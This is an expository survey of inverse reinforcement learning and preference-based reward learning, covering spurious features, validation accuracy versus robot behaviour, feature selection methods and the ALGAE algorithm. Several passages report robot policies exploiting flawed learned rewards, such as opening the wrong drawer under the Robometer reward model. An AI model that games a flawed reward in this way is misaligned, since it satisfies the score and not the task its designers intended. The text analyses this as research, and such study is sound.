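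Itch Scratching remained unsolved even after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, added data, enlarged the network and made every label correct. Scratching requires contact with the right spot, movement between one contact and the next, and limited force. All three could be worked out from the inputs, but the network did not learn the combination. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added an input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This input helped even though the others already determined it, so a shorter feature list is not always better.

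### Validation accuracy and behaviour

In Reacher, removing the distractors slightly raised validation and test accuracy on held-out comparisons, so someone choosing between the two feature lists by validation score would have chosen correctly. But the difference in accuracy was small compared with the difference in behaviour, and validation accuracy was a poor guide across the other experiments.

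The clearest examples come from tests with imperfect labels. One simulated user chose between trajectories with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better one, and so mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. Another skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots did far worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

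Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could also measure how far each learned reward was from it. They used EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that depends on the situations used to compare them. The table gives the distances for Feeding with distractors. A distance of zero would mean that the rewards are equivalent.

| Labels | Distance from true reward, training situations | Distance from true reward, situations met in reinforcement learning |
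|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was a better match on the training data but a worse match in the states the robot visited. The same was true of a larger network compared with a smaller one. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data estimates only how well the reward matches on data like the training data.

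The mix of trajectories probably also made the test easy. Many pairs contrasted a fairly competent trajectory with a fairly random one, and almost any feature that correlates with competence can tell them apart. High accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence about trajectories that score unusually well for the wrong reason, which are the ones reinforcement learning selects for.

### When the salient features are missing

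Tien and colleagues also hid some of the salient inputs in Feeding, including information about where the food was. With all salient inputs visible, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded with a rate of 0.973. With some hidden, the rate was 0.040. (The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 in the main results, where all salient inputs were also visible, so success in Feeding seems to vary a good deal between set-ups.)

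The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward put too much weight on the salient inputs it still had, such as the spoon's position, and some weight on a joint angle and two motor commands that had no effect on the true reward. The same faults combine in the earlier kitchen example, where the feature list omits the stove, so the learner attributes the owner's detours to the ball.

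A robot that could not observe the hidden inputs but trained on the true reward still had a success rate of 0.990. The robot therefore did not need these inputs to do the task, but the reward learner needed them to explain why one trajectory was better than another.

Missing features were also easier to detect. The EPIC distance on the training situations was 0.684 with hidden inputs and 0.165 with full information, so in this case the fit on the training data predicted the robot's behaviour. An engineer cannot calculate EPIC without the true reward, but the result suggests that ordinary validation is more likely to reveal missing features than an excess of them.

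### Penalties and fresh comparisons

Because the failures occurred in unfamiliar situations, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for leaving familiar ones. They trained a second network to distinguish the reward's training data from the situations that robots reached later, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. None of four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 helped, and performance became worse. The second network did not change during reinforcement learning, so the robot could look for states that the network misjudged, as it did with the reward.

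*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports better results with a different penalty, which limits how much a policy can differ from a reference policy in how often it visits each state. Policies trained without a penalty exploited the flawed reward in all of the paper's environments. Tien and colleagues' failure is therefore stronger evidence against their penalty than against the general approach.

They also made a preliminary attempt to correct the reward with new data. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old trajectories and with each other, and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the robots still behaved badly. Although this was not a direct test of IRL, it is a reason for caution about the advantage of IRL described above, because new examples of the learner's own behaviour did not correct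 the reward within 50 rounds.

### Later benchmarks

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the problem with less computation. "Offline" means the learner works from a fixed set of trajectories. In three of the tasks, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the agent can also calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a particular position or colour 90% of the time in training and varies freely in the test.

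In five runs on the same task, the same method sometimes learned the real goal and sometimes the spurious one. In a task with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning achieved an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. As with the stove and the ball, the data did not strongly favour either explanation, so small differences between runs could determine which one the method learned. An engineer who trained the reward only once could easily get a good result by luck.

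Chen and colleagues' own method, IMPEC, selects the trajectories whose rank would give the most information about the reward, and the user makes enough comparisons to place each one in a single ordered list. With the same number of questions to the user, it raised the average return in the lava task to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. In a separate comparison with 25 runs each, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with ordinary learning. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference in failures has a p-value of 0.08 and only one of the six tasks showed an improvement with a p-value below 0.05.

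Ordinary learning needed ten times as many comparisons as IMPEC to become equally consistent, and it still failed in some runs with six times as many. Extra data could help here because the correlations were imperfect, so a larger dataset contained more trajectories in which they did not hold.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a perfect correlation between size and colour. A simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped for the test. The table shows how often a reward trained on one task ranked pairs correctly when it received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and when it received camera images instead. Guessing would score 0.5.

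| Task | Numbers, training colours | Numbers, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

The scores with training colours do not show which rewards will fail. In the Pull task with images, the reward ranked every pair correctly before the swap, but ranked the wrong cube higher about 95% of the time after it. Rewards with numerical inputs did better, probably because size was a separate input and the network did not have to infer it from pixels.

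Varied training data helped without any change to the method. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, and a single reward trained on images from all four scored 0.533 on Pick and 0.587 on Pull after the swap. The reward took a description of each task as input, so it could still associate a colour with each task. This may be why the improvement was incomplete.

Hwang and colleagues' method adds a stated reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part that corresponds to the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. With reasons, accuracy after the swap was at least 0.96 on all four tasks with images. In a version with numerical inputs and two tasks, adding reasons raised accuracy on Pick from 0.600 to 0.820, and accuracy was still 0.783 when only a quarter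 of the comparisons had reasons. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on Pick from 0.573 to 0.693 without reasons and from 0.733 to 0.913 with them. The reasons were computer-generated and always correct, and real users would be less reliable.

In a further set of tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy in shifted conditions and the success of the resulting policy. This supports testing rewards on shifted data. However, their policies learned from recorded trajectories rather than by exploring freely, so they had fewer chances to find behaviour like the spinning arm.

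### Larger reward models and physical robots

Robot developers now also use large reward models that judge camera images against a written instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, Robometer, in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The upper drawer's movement is irrelevant to the instruction, but Robometer gave high scores for opening it.

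Training with Robometer raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, and the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. Because the success rate improved, a developer who monitored only that figure would have missed the problem, whereas anyone who watched the robot in Tien and colleagues' tasks would have noticed the failure.

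Luo and colleagues also worked out why Robometer's accuracy looked good. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer one. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of the failures before training, and successes scored higher than the other failures about 91% of the time, so the average came to 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

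Their explanation of which outcomes training makes more common uses the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best new policy multiplies each trajectory's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the trajectory's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all the old policy's attempts. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures should both have become more common, and they did.

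A developer can therefore run a test before training by letting the initial policy act, sorting the outcomes, and checking whether any type of failure scores above average. In tasks where one outcome mainly replaces another, the developer compares those two. Luo and colleagues' predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Each test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But someone has to think of the type of failure in advance, and the initial policy has to produce it sometimes. The test would not have revealed the spinning arm unless the arm already spun occasionally.

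Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. Few other groups have measured how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops reflecting the task. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such scoring models, calls this question largely undeveloped in robotics and notes that each model's robustness is reported by its own developers.

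Another approach is to learn less of the reward from data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) starts from a handwritten reward and uses preferences only to learn a correction. On a set of tasks where the handwritten reward leads to bad behaviour, this worked better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer preferences.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a case similar to the ball beside the stove. A robot arm should avoid passing over a laptop, and an irrelevant cup stands next to it. When the user corrected the robot by moving its arm away from the laptop, the arm also moved away from the cup, and none of the four models tested learned that only the laptop mattered. When the corrections instead moved the laptop and kept the robot's motion fixed,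 a model that received the arm's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves marked too wide an area as undesirable, and an older method failed because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. The researchers generated the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

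## Choosing features before the reward is learned

Tien and colleagues could remove Reacher's distractors because they knew the true reward. An engineer who has only demonstrations must use them to work out which features matter. Several IRL methods try to do this automatically. They start with a long list of candidate features and keep or weight each one according to how well it explains the demonstrated behaviour.

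### Building features from a large pool

Early IRL algorithms required the user to supply a short list of suitable features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a large pool of simple components, many of them irrelevant. Their algorithm, FIRL, builds features by joining components with "and". On a highway, one component might record whether a police car is close and another whether the driver is speeding. Joining them gives a feature that equals 1 only when both conditions hold, so the reward can penalise speeding near the police without penalising it elsewhere, which a weighted sum of the two components can't do.

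FIRL alternates between two steps:

1. It looks for a reward, with a free value in each state, that makes the demonstrated actions the best ones available. Many rewards do, so it picks the one closest to what its current features can express. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.
2. It fits a regression tree to that reward. The tree divides the states by one component, such as whether a police car is close, then divides each group again by another component, so that the states in each group have similar rewards. Each final group corresponds to a chain of conditions, and these chains become the features for the next round.

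The tree should not split on a component that doesn't help to predict the reward, so that component should drop out. But if the ball always lies beside the stove, splitting on either one separates the same states, so the tree may split on the ball instead of the stove.

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with other methods on a simulated highway. The table shows the results for an expert who drives fast but avoids speeding in the right-hand lane. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns a weighted sum of the given features. MMPBoost also constructs new features but has no mechanism for discarding irrelevant ones.

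| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature counts | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started with one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Levine and colleagues report that the irrelevant features overwhelmed MMPBoost. They then gave it an advantage by starting it with a single feature they knew was relevant and letting it add others. Its average speed now equalled the expert's, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, the one thing the expert avoided. Its share of mispredicted actions was only 1.2 percentage points higher than FIRL's, so action agreement barely reflected the fault. The distance between its feature counts and the expert's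 was three and a half times as large as FIRL's.

Levine and colleagues claim that a reward learned with the constructed features can transfer to any new environment in which the components are defined. They show videos of the learned policies on a stretch of highway that they did not use for training, but they do not say whether the figures in the table come from that stretch.

FIRL also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the owner of the kitchen robot once carelessly brushes past the stove, FIRL has to find a reward under which this is optimal, and it may only be able to do so by using an irrelevant component.

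### A relevance weight for each feature

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the perfect demonstrator with the maximum-entropy model, which allows for mistakes. Their new algorithm, GPIRL, represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from its values at a few points. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at two points should agree:

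k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²)

Here x and y are the feature values of two states, β sets the overall variation in reward, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. Suppose two states differ only in their distance from the ball, by 3 units. If the relevance of this distance is 1, the exponential is about 0.01, so the two rewards can be almost unrelated. If its relevance is 0, the exponential is 1 and the two states must have the same reward.

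The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference states, consisting of the states in the demonstrations and some random ones.
2. Propose a reward for each reference state and a relevance for each feature. The Gaussian process then fills in the reward everywhere else.
3. Score the proposal. The score rises with the probability of the demonstrated actions and with the simplicity of the reward, and a penalty of Σ log(1 + λₖ) pushes the relevances towards zero.
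4. Adjust the rewards and relevances to improve the score until no small change helps. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so for some kernels the algorithm restarts it from several random points.

The fitted process can then predict rewards in a new environment from the feature values there.

This penalty treats duplicate features differently from the squared penalty, which divided the weight equally between stove and ball. If the robot's distances from the two are always equal, the kernel depends only on the sum of their relevances, s. The penalty is the logarithm of (1 + λ₁)(1 + λ₂) = 1 + s + λ₁λ₂, which for a given s is smallest when one relevance is zero. GPIRL therefore favours a reward that depends on only one of the two objects. Either object gives the same score, so which one GPIRL selects depends on where the search starts.

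Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a grid of 32 × 32 cells containing randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The features recorded the distance to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour. Only two outer colours affected the true reward. Cells within 3 steps of the first colour had a negative reward, or a positive one if they were also within 2 steps of the second. With 12 colours, 22 of the 24 distances were therefore irrelevant. The simulated demonstrations were only 8 steps long.

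For each learned reward, Levine and colleagues measured regret in the training grid and in 4 new grids, repeating each test 8 times. With at least 16 demonstrations (128 steps in total), GPIRL's rewards consistently did as well as the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL's performance did not drop as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse, even with a penalty that favours using few features.

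The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the relevance weights, because a weighted sum of distances could not express the true reward. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are known. GPIRL's steady performance with added colours is better evidence that it can ignore distractors. However, these distractors were linked to the salient colours only by chance, so the test is more like the earlier example of the blue floor tiles than that of the ball beside the stove.

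In a second test, the expert drove as fast as possible on a highway but slowed down near police vehicles. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods on the training highway, but much better on new highways. Comparing the methods only on the training highway would have missed most of the difference. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training highway without expressing it in the correct features. GPIRL performed about as well in tests with 2 to 16 human demonstrations.

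A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each predicted reward. Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot could use it to avoid states where the reward is uncertain, or to request demonstrations there. This would help when a feature with high relevance takes an unfamiliar value, but not when GPIRL has wrongly given a feature little or no relevance. If GPIRL gave all the relevance to the ball, the process would treat a state beside the stove and far from the ball as a familiar safe state, and would predict a high reward with little uncertainty.

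In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) returned to features joined by "and" but used a probabilistic method to find them. They report accurate predictions of taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records.

### Ranking features by correlation

FIRL and GPIRL select features while they learn the reward. Baimukashev and colleagues select them beforehand, which takes less computation because they don't have to train a policy for every candidate list. They tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and swinging a two-link arm above a given height (Acrobot).

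Their method has four steps:

1. List the candidates, which are the state variables, their squares and the products of every pair. With d state variables there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 for CartPole's four variables. Fitting a reward to all of them would match the mean and covariance of the expert's states.
2. Estimate how typical each expert trajectory is. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on every state in the demonstrations and averages their heights, so states in crowded regions get a high probability. A trajectory's label is the sum of the logarithms of its states' probabilities.
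3. Rank the candidates by how well their feature counts predict the labels. The score is the F-statistic, which for one feature and N trajectories is F = (N − 2)r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between counts and labels.
4. Keep the highest-ranked features and learn their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

The third step is motivated by the maximum-entropy model, in which log p(τ) = θ·φ(τ) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If Z is the same for every trajectory, a trajectory's log-probability rises and falls with its reward, so a feature with a large weight should help predict that log-probability. But Z depends on where a trajectory starts, and Baimukashev and colleagues used random starting states, so the labels partly reflect the starting state rather than the reward. Multiplying the probabilities of separate states also ignores their order.

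The table compares the resulting policies by their average true reward over ten test runs. Higher is better. In CartPole, the score is the number of steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 500.

| Task | State variables only | Hand-picked features | All candidates | Selected features | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −467.78 | −214.13 | −220.81 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
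| CartPole | 8.4 | 92.86 | 114.71 | 454.9 | 500.00 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −500 | −132.32 | −134.64 | −73.50 |

Selection made almost no difference in Pendulum and Acrobot, but in CartPole the policy learned from all the candidate features dropped the pole after about 115 steps. The full list contains every selected feature, so some weights would have worked, but the learner did not find them. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations may be responsible. They don't report scoring a failing policy and a good one with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did, so the reinforcement learning could also be at fault. The scores are averages over test runs, not over repeated training runs, so a single unlucky training run could account for the result.

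Whatever the cause, the failure occurred in the task's ordinary conditions, so a developer would have noticed it by comparing the policy's behaviour with the expert's, without knowing the true reward.

Baimukashev and colleagues also compared the states each policy visited with those the expert visited. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of points has to move to match another. In Pendulum and Acrobot, the distance was considerably smaller with the selected features than with the full list, which they saw as a benefit of a concise list. But both sets of features led to almost the same true reward, so most of the extra distance came from differences that hardly mattered to the task.

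### What the ranking can miss

The F-statistic shows which features predict the expert's usual behaviour, but a spurious feature and a salient one can predict it equally well. In the kitchen with routes A and B, the stove count and the ball count are equal on every trip, so they correlate equally with the labels and receive the same rank.

The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose the owner makes 100 trips and passes the stove on 10 of them, with the ball beside it on 9 of those 10 and elsewhere on the other. Assume that she never passes the ball on its own and that a trip's label depends only on whether she passed the stove. The ball count then has a correlation of about −0.94 with the labels and an F-statistic of about 790, whereas a feature unrelated to the labels averages about 1. Any reasonable cut-off would keep the ball. (ALGAE relies on a language model's judgement about which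 features matter instead of on such a statistic.)

The ranking can also discard salient features. If the owner reaches the sink on every trip, her sink count never varies and so cannot correlate with anything, even though reaching the sink is the purpose of the trip. The problem gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more consistent. Varied starting positions reduce it in the experiments, because even an expert has to behave differently when the pole starts at a different angle.

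Scoring features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, such as speed and closeness to the police. The list of candidates includes products of pairs of features, which helps with simple combinations. Scoring features separately can also fill the top of the ranking with near-duplicates of one good feature.

Baimukashev and colleagues did not test the method with a handful of human demonstrations or in a changed scene, where an irrelevant feature would do most harm. They used 200 expert trajectories for Pendulum, 200 for CartPole and 100 for Acrobot, all from policies trained on the true reward. If the CartPole expert balanced the pole for 500 steps each time, it provided 100,000 steps of data. The test runs varied only the starting conditions, so any correlation that came from the task itself would have held in them too.

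### Readable rewards for running robots

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to four simulated robots that have to run or hop forwards, and added products of three variables to the candidate features. One of the robots, HalfCheetah, has 17 state variables, which gives 1,139 candidates if the list includes every product, and there were only 150 expert trajectories. If all the candidates were irrelevant and independent, the strongest correlation would still be about 0.27 by chance. The real figure would be somewhat lower because many of the products overlap.

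The new version estimates how likely each state is to follow the previous one, so the order of states now affects the labels. It also uses cross-validation and adds trajectories from a barely trained robot, with labels drawn at random from the range of the lowest tenth of the expert labels. Baimukashev and colleagues added these trajectories to reduce overfitting. The trajectories should also help with features that never vary in the expert's behaviour, since a barely trained robot often fails to do what the expert always does. However, almost any feature that correlates with competence separates an expert from a beginner, as in Tien and colleagues' comparisons, so the ranking may favour such features whether or not they are salient.

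| Robot | Features kept | State variables only | Hand-built features | Selected features | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |

The selected features gave a higher average true reward than the other feature lists on all four robots. They also did better than two methods that learn a neural-network reward with 609 parameters. But Baimukashev and colleagues didn't repeat their earlier paper's comparison with the full set of candidate features, so the results don't show how much harm the discarded features would have done.

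HalfCheetah's reward has only 12 terms, so a person can read it. The term for forward speed has a weight of 1.59. Doubling that weight and learning a new policy raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. However, the speeds varied so much that the three ranges overlap.

Another term has a weight of −1.24 on the square of what the paper describes as an angular velocity. Baimukashev and colleagues call this sensible because the robot should mainly move forwards. But the true reward depends only on forward distance and motor torques, so the feature is non-salient by the definition used here. It may be a proxy for torque, which the learner could not observe. A readable reward lets an engineer find such a term, but she may leave it in if she can think of a plausible reason for it.

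The learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward over HalfCheetah's expert trajectories. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the two agree on behaviour unlike the expert's. Baimukashev and colleagues also argue that a reward based only on states is robust to changes in how the robot moves, but they did not test this. They name the lack of physical robots and human demonstrations as a limitation.

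### Using more than one scene

An engineer can detect some ambiguous features before fitting a reward, without knowing what the demonstrator wants. The documentation of econirl, a software package for IRL, gives an example from a simulated taxi task. Two of the task's three features had the same value for every action available in a state, so they cancelled out and their weights could not be inferred from any choices. One method's weights could drift as a result, and its policy collapsed in one of three runs. The documentation recommends checking the rank of the differences in features between actions, which is the number of independent directions in which those differences vary.

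The same check shows why moving the ball was enough to determine both weights in the kitchen. Routes A and B differ by (1, 1) in their stove and ball counts, and routes C and D differ by (−1, 2). These are two independent directions, which match the two unknown weights. A rank check would still pass if the ball had moved on only one trip in a hundred, so the engineer should also look at how much the features vary in each direction.

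*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) makes direct use of differences between environments. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers, on trajectories from two versions of a task. It then learns a reward from the compressed states and uses it in a third version. One example is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with different legs disabled in each version. According to the paper, the leg positions an agent visits change between versions while the torso's states stay mostly the same, so a reward based on the torso should transfer better. The paper reports high-quality behaviour in the third version.

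When choosing features, stability across environments is a better guide than correlation within one, because moving the ball between two kitchens would show that the owner's distance from it is not stable. But this test only removes correlations that the chosen environments break. If the ball lies beside the stove in both kitchens, the owner's distance from the ball looks as stable as the distance from the stove.

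Other recent work relies on experience from related tasks and does not select features explicitly. In *Generalize and Guide* (2026), Liu and Zhang tested this approach on maze navigation, block stacking and robot manipulation, with few expert demonstrations and substantial variation between scenes, conditions that Baimukashev and colleagues' experiments left out. They reported an average success rate of 81.2%, which was 24.7 percentage points above the average for the strongest competing method on each task. However, the success rate does not show whether the learned rewards ignored irrelevant features.

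## ALGAE: adding one feature at a time until behaviour matches

ALGAE starts with too few features and adds more, whereas feature selection cuts down a long list of candidates. After each addition, the algorithm refits the reward, plans a trajectory with it and compares that trajectory with the demonstration. It stops when the two are close enough. If the list never grows beyond what the demonstrations require, irrelevant features should have little chance to gain weight. This depends on where the new features come from and on the rule for when to stop adding them.

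### A person teaches the missing feature

In an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the new features come from a person. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a robot arm that carries a cup and follows its current reward until someone pushes it onto a different path. The robot works out how the push changed its feature counts, then calculates the most efficient push that would have changed them in the same way. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something that is missing from the list. The robot's confidence in its features is

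β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the person's push and a* is the efficient one. Above a threshold, the robot adjusts its weights. Below the threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

She does this with feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, she puts the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She gives no numbers, so the robot learns only that the feature was stronger in each earlier state than in each later one. But a trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 such pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the feature values of states instead of the rewards of trajectories. A second term in the training objective pushes all traces towards the same starting value and the same final value.

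Twelve volunteers taught three features in simulation, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network's output. The difference from features taught by experts was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. All twelve volunteers had technical backgrounds.

A taught feature can have irrelevant inputs of its own. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train the network on the robot's positions and orientations together, because the two were spuriously correlated, so they gave it only one or the other. The confidence test also checks only for missing features, so a low value leads to adding a feature, but the test never leads to removing one.

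### How ALGAE works

ALGAE gets its new features from a language model. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Such models learn from large amounts of human writing, which contains a good deal of common sense about what matters to people. For example, people often write about keeping away from hot stoves but seldom about keeping away from balls.

The algorithm starts with an incomplete list of features and repeats these steps:

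1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Compute the trajectory with the highest reward under those weights.
3. Measure the distance between this trajectory and the demonstration. If it is within a threshold ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, give the language model a description of the task and the scene, the demonstration, the robot's trajectory (labelled as incorrect) and the names of the features already on the list. Ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
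5. Ask the language model for code that computes this feature, add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

Ideally, the algorithm would search for the features and weights that are jointly most probable given the demonstrations. That search is too hard to do directly, so ALGAE holds one fixed while it improves the other. It uses the language model's answer instead of calculating which feature is most probable. Peng and colleagues show the model a trajectory rather than the current weights because they expect a trajectory to be easier to interpret. If several features could explain the difference, ALGAE prompts the model for the most likely one.

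The distance in step 3 is

‖φ*(robot) − φ*(demonstrator)‖

where φ* stands for the counts of the true salient features. Peng and colleagues could calculate it because they had chosen the true reward themselves.

### One pass with a stove and a ball

A small grid with invented numbers shows what the loop can and cannot correct. The robot starts in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner in eight moves, so it can only go right or down, which leaves 70 possible routes. A stove stands in the top right corner, and the owner wants the robot to stay as far away from it as possible. She demonstrates the route that goes all the way down and then right. An irrelevant ball lies either in the centre of the grid or on the square just left of the stove.

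Each feature is a distance in steps, added up over the nine squares of the route.

| Route | Goal | Stove | Ball in the centre | Ball beside the stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: down, then right | 36 | 52 | 28 | 45 |
| Robot's first plan: right, then down | 36 | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Average of all 70 routes | 36 | 36 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

At first the list contains only the distance to the goal. Every route has the same count, 36, so they all get the same fitted reward. Suppose the robot goes right and then down, across the stove. Of the salient features, only the distance to the stove differs between this route and the demonstrated one, so the two trajectories are 52 − 20 = 32 apart and the loop continues.

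With the ball in the centre, the two routes have the same ball count, so the distance to the ball cannot explain why one is better, but the distance to the stove can. Once the language model has named the distance to the stove as a feature, the gradient for its weight starts at 52 − 36 = 16, so the weight rises. Any positive weight makes the demonstrated route the best of the 70. The distance between the trajectories then falls to zero, and the loop stops with two features, neither of which is the distance to the ball.

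With the ball beside the stove, the demonstrated route is farther from both objects, and only the language model's common sense favours the stove. If the model selects the ball, the gradient for the ball's weight starts at 45 − 30.6 = 14.4, and any positive weight again makes the demonstrated route the best one. The distance is then zero, so the loop stops with the wrong feature. If the ball is later moved to the bottom left corner, the route farthest from it goes right and then down, straight across the stove. The stopping test could not prevent this, even though it used the true features, because the behaviour in the training scene was exactly right.

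The language model might also name the ball when it lies in the centre, for example by misreading a list of coordinates. The demonstration's count of 28 is the highest of any route, so the ball gets a positive weight unless a penalty keeps that weight at zero. The demonstrated route and the robot's first plan now tie for the highest reward. If the robot chooses its first plan again, the loop continues and can add the stove, but the ball stays on the list and keeps some weight. In another kitchen, the robot may then go out of its way to avoid a ball.

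### Results in simulation

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on three 5 × 5 grids and a simulated seven-joint arm whose states each consisted of 97 numbers. In the grids, the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or visit water, and irrelevant objects such as a ball stood in random places. The arm carried a cup of coffee and had to keep it away from a laptop, close to the table, upright or away from a person. They tested each of these seven preferences separately, starting with a feature list that lacked the one feature that mattered.

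The learned rewards were then tested in new scenes, where either the goal or the relevant object had moved. Each score is the true reward of the robot's trajectory, scaled so that the worst possible trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1, then averaged over five randomly chosen scenes and three random seeds. A robot that has learned nothing can still score well above 0. In the worked example, a route with the average stove count would score (36 − 20) / (52 − 20) = 0.5.

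There were three alternatives to ALGAE. The first learned a reward directly from the full state. The second asked GPT-4o for all the features at once and fitted their weights to the demonstrations. The third asked GPT-4o for the weights as well as the features.

| Preference and change | ALGAE | Full state | All features at once | Features and weights from GPT-4o | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
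| Stove, moved goal | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Stove, moved object | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Laptop, moved goal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Laptop, moved object | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Table, moved goal | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
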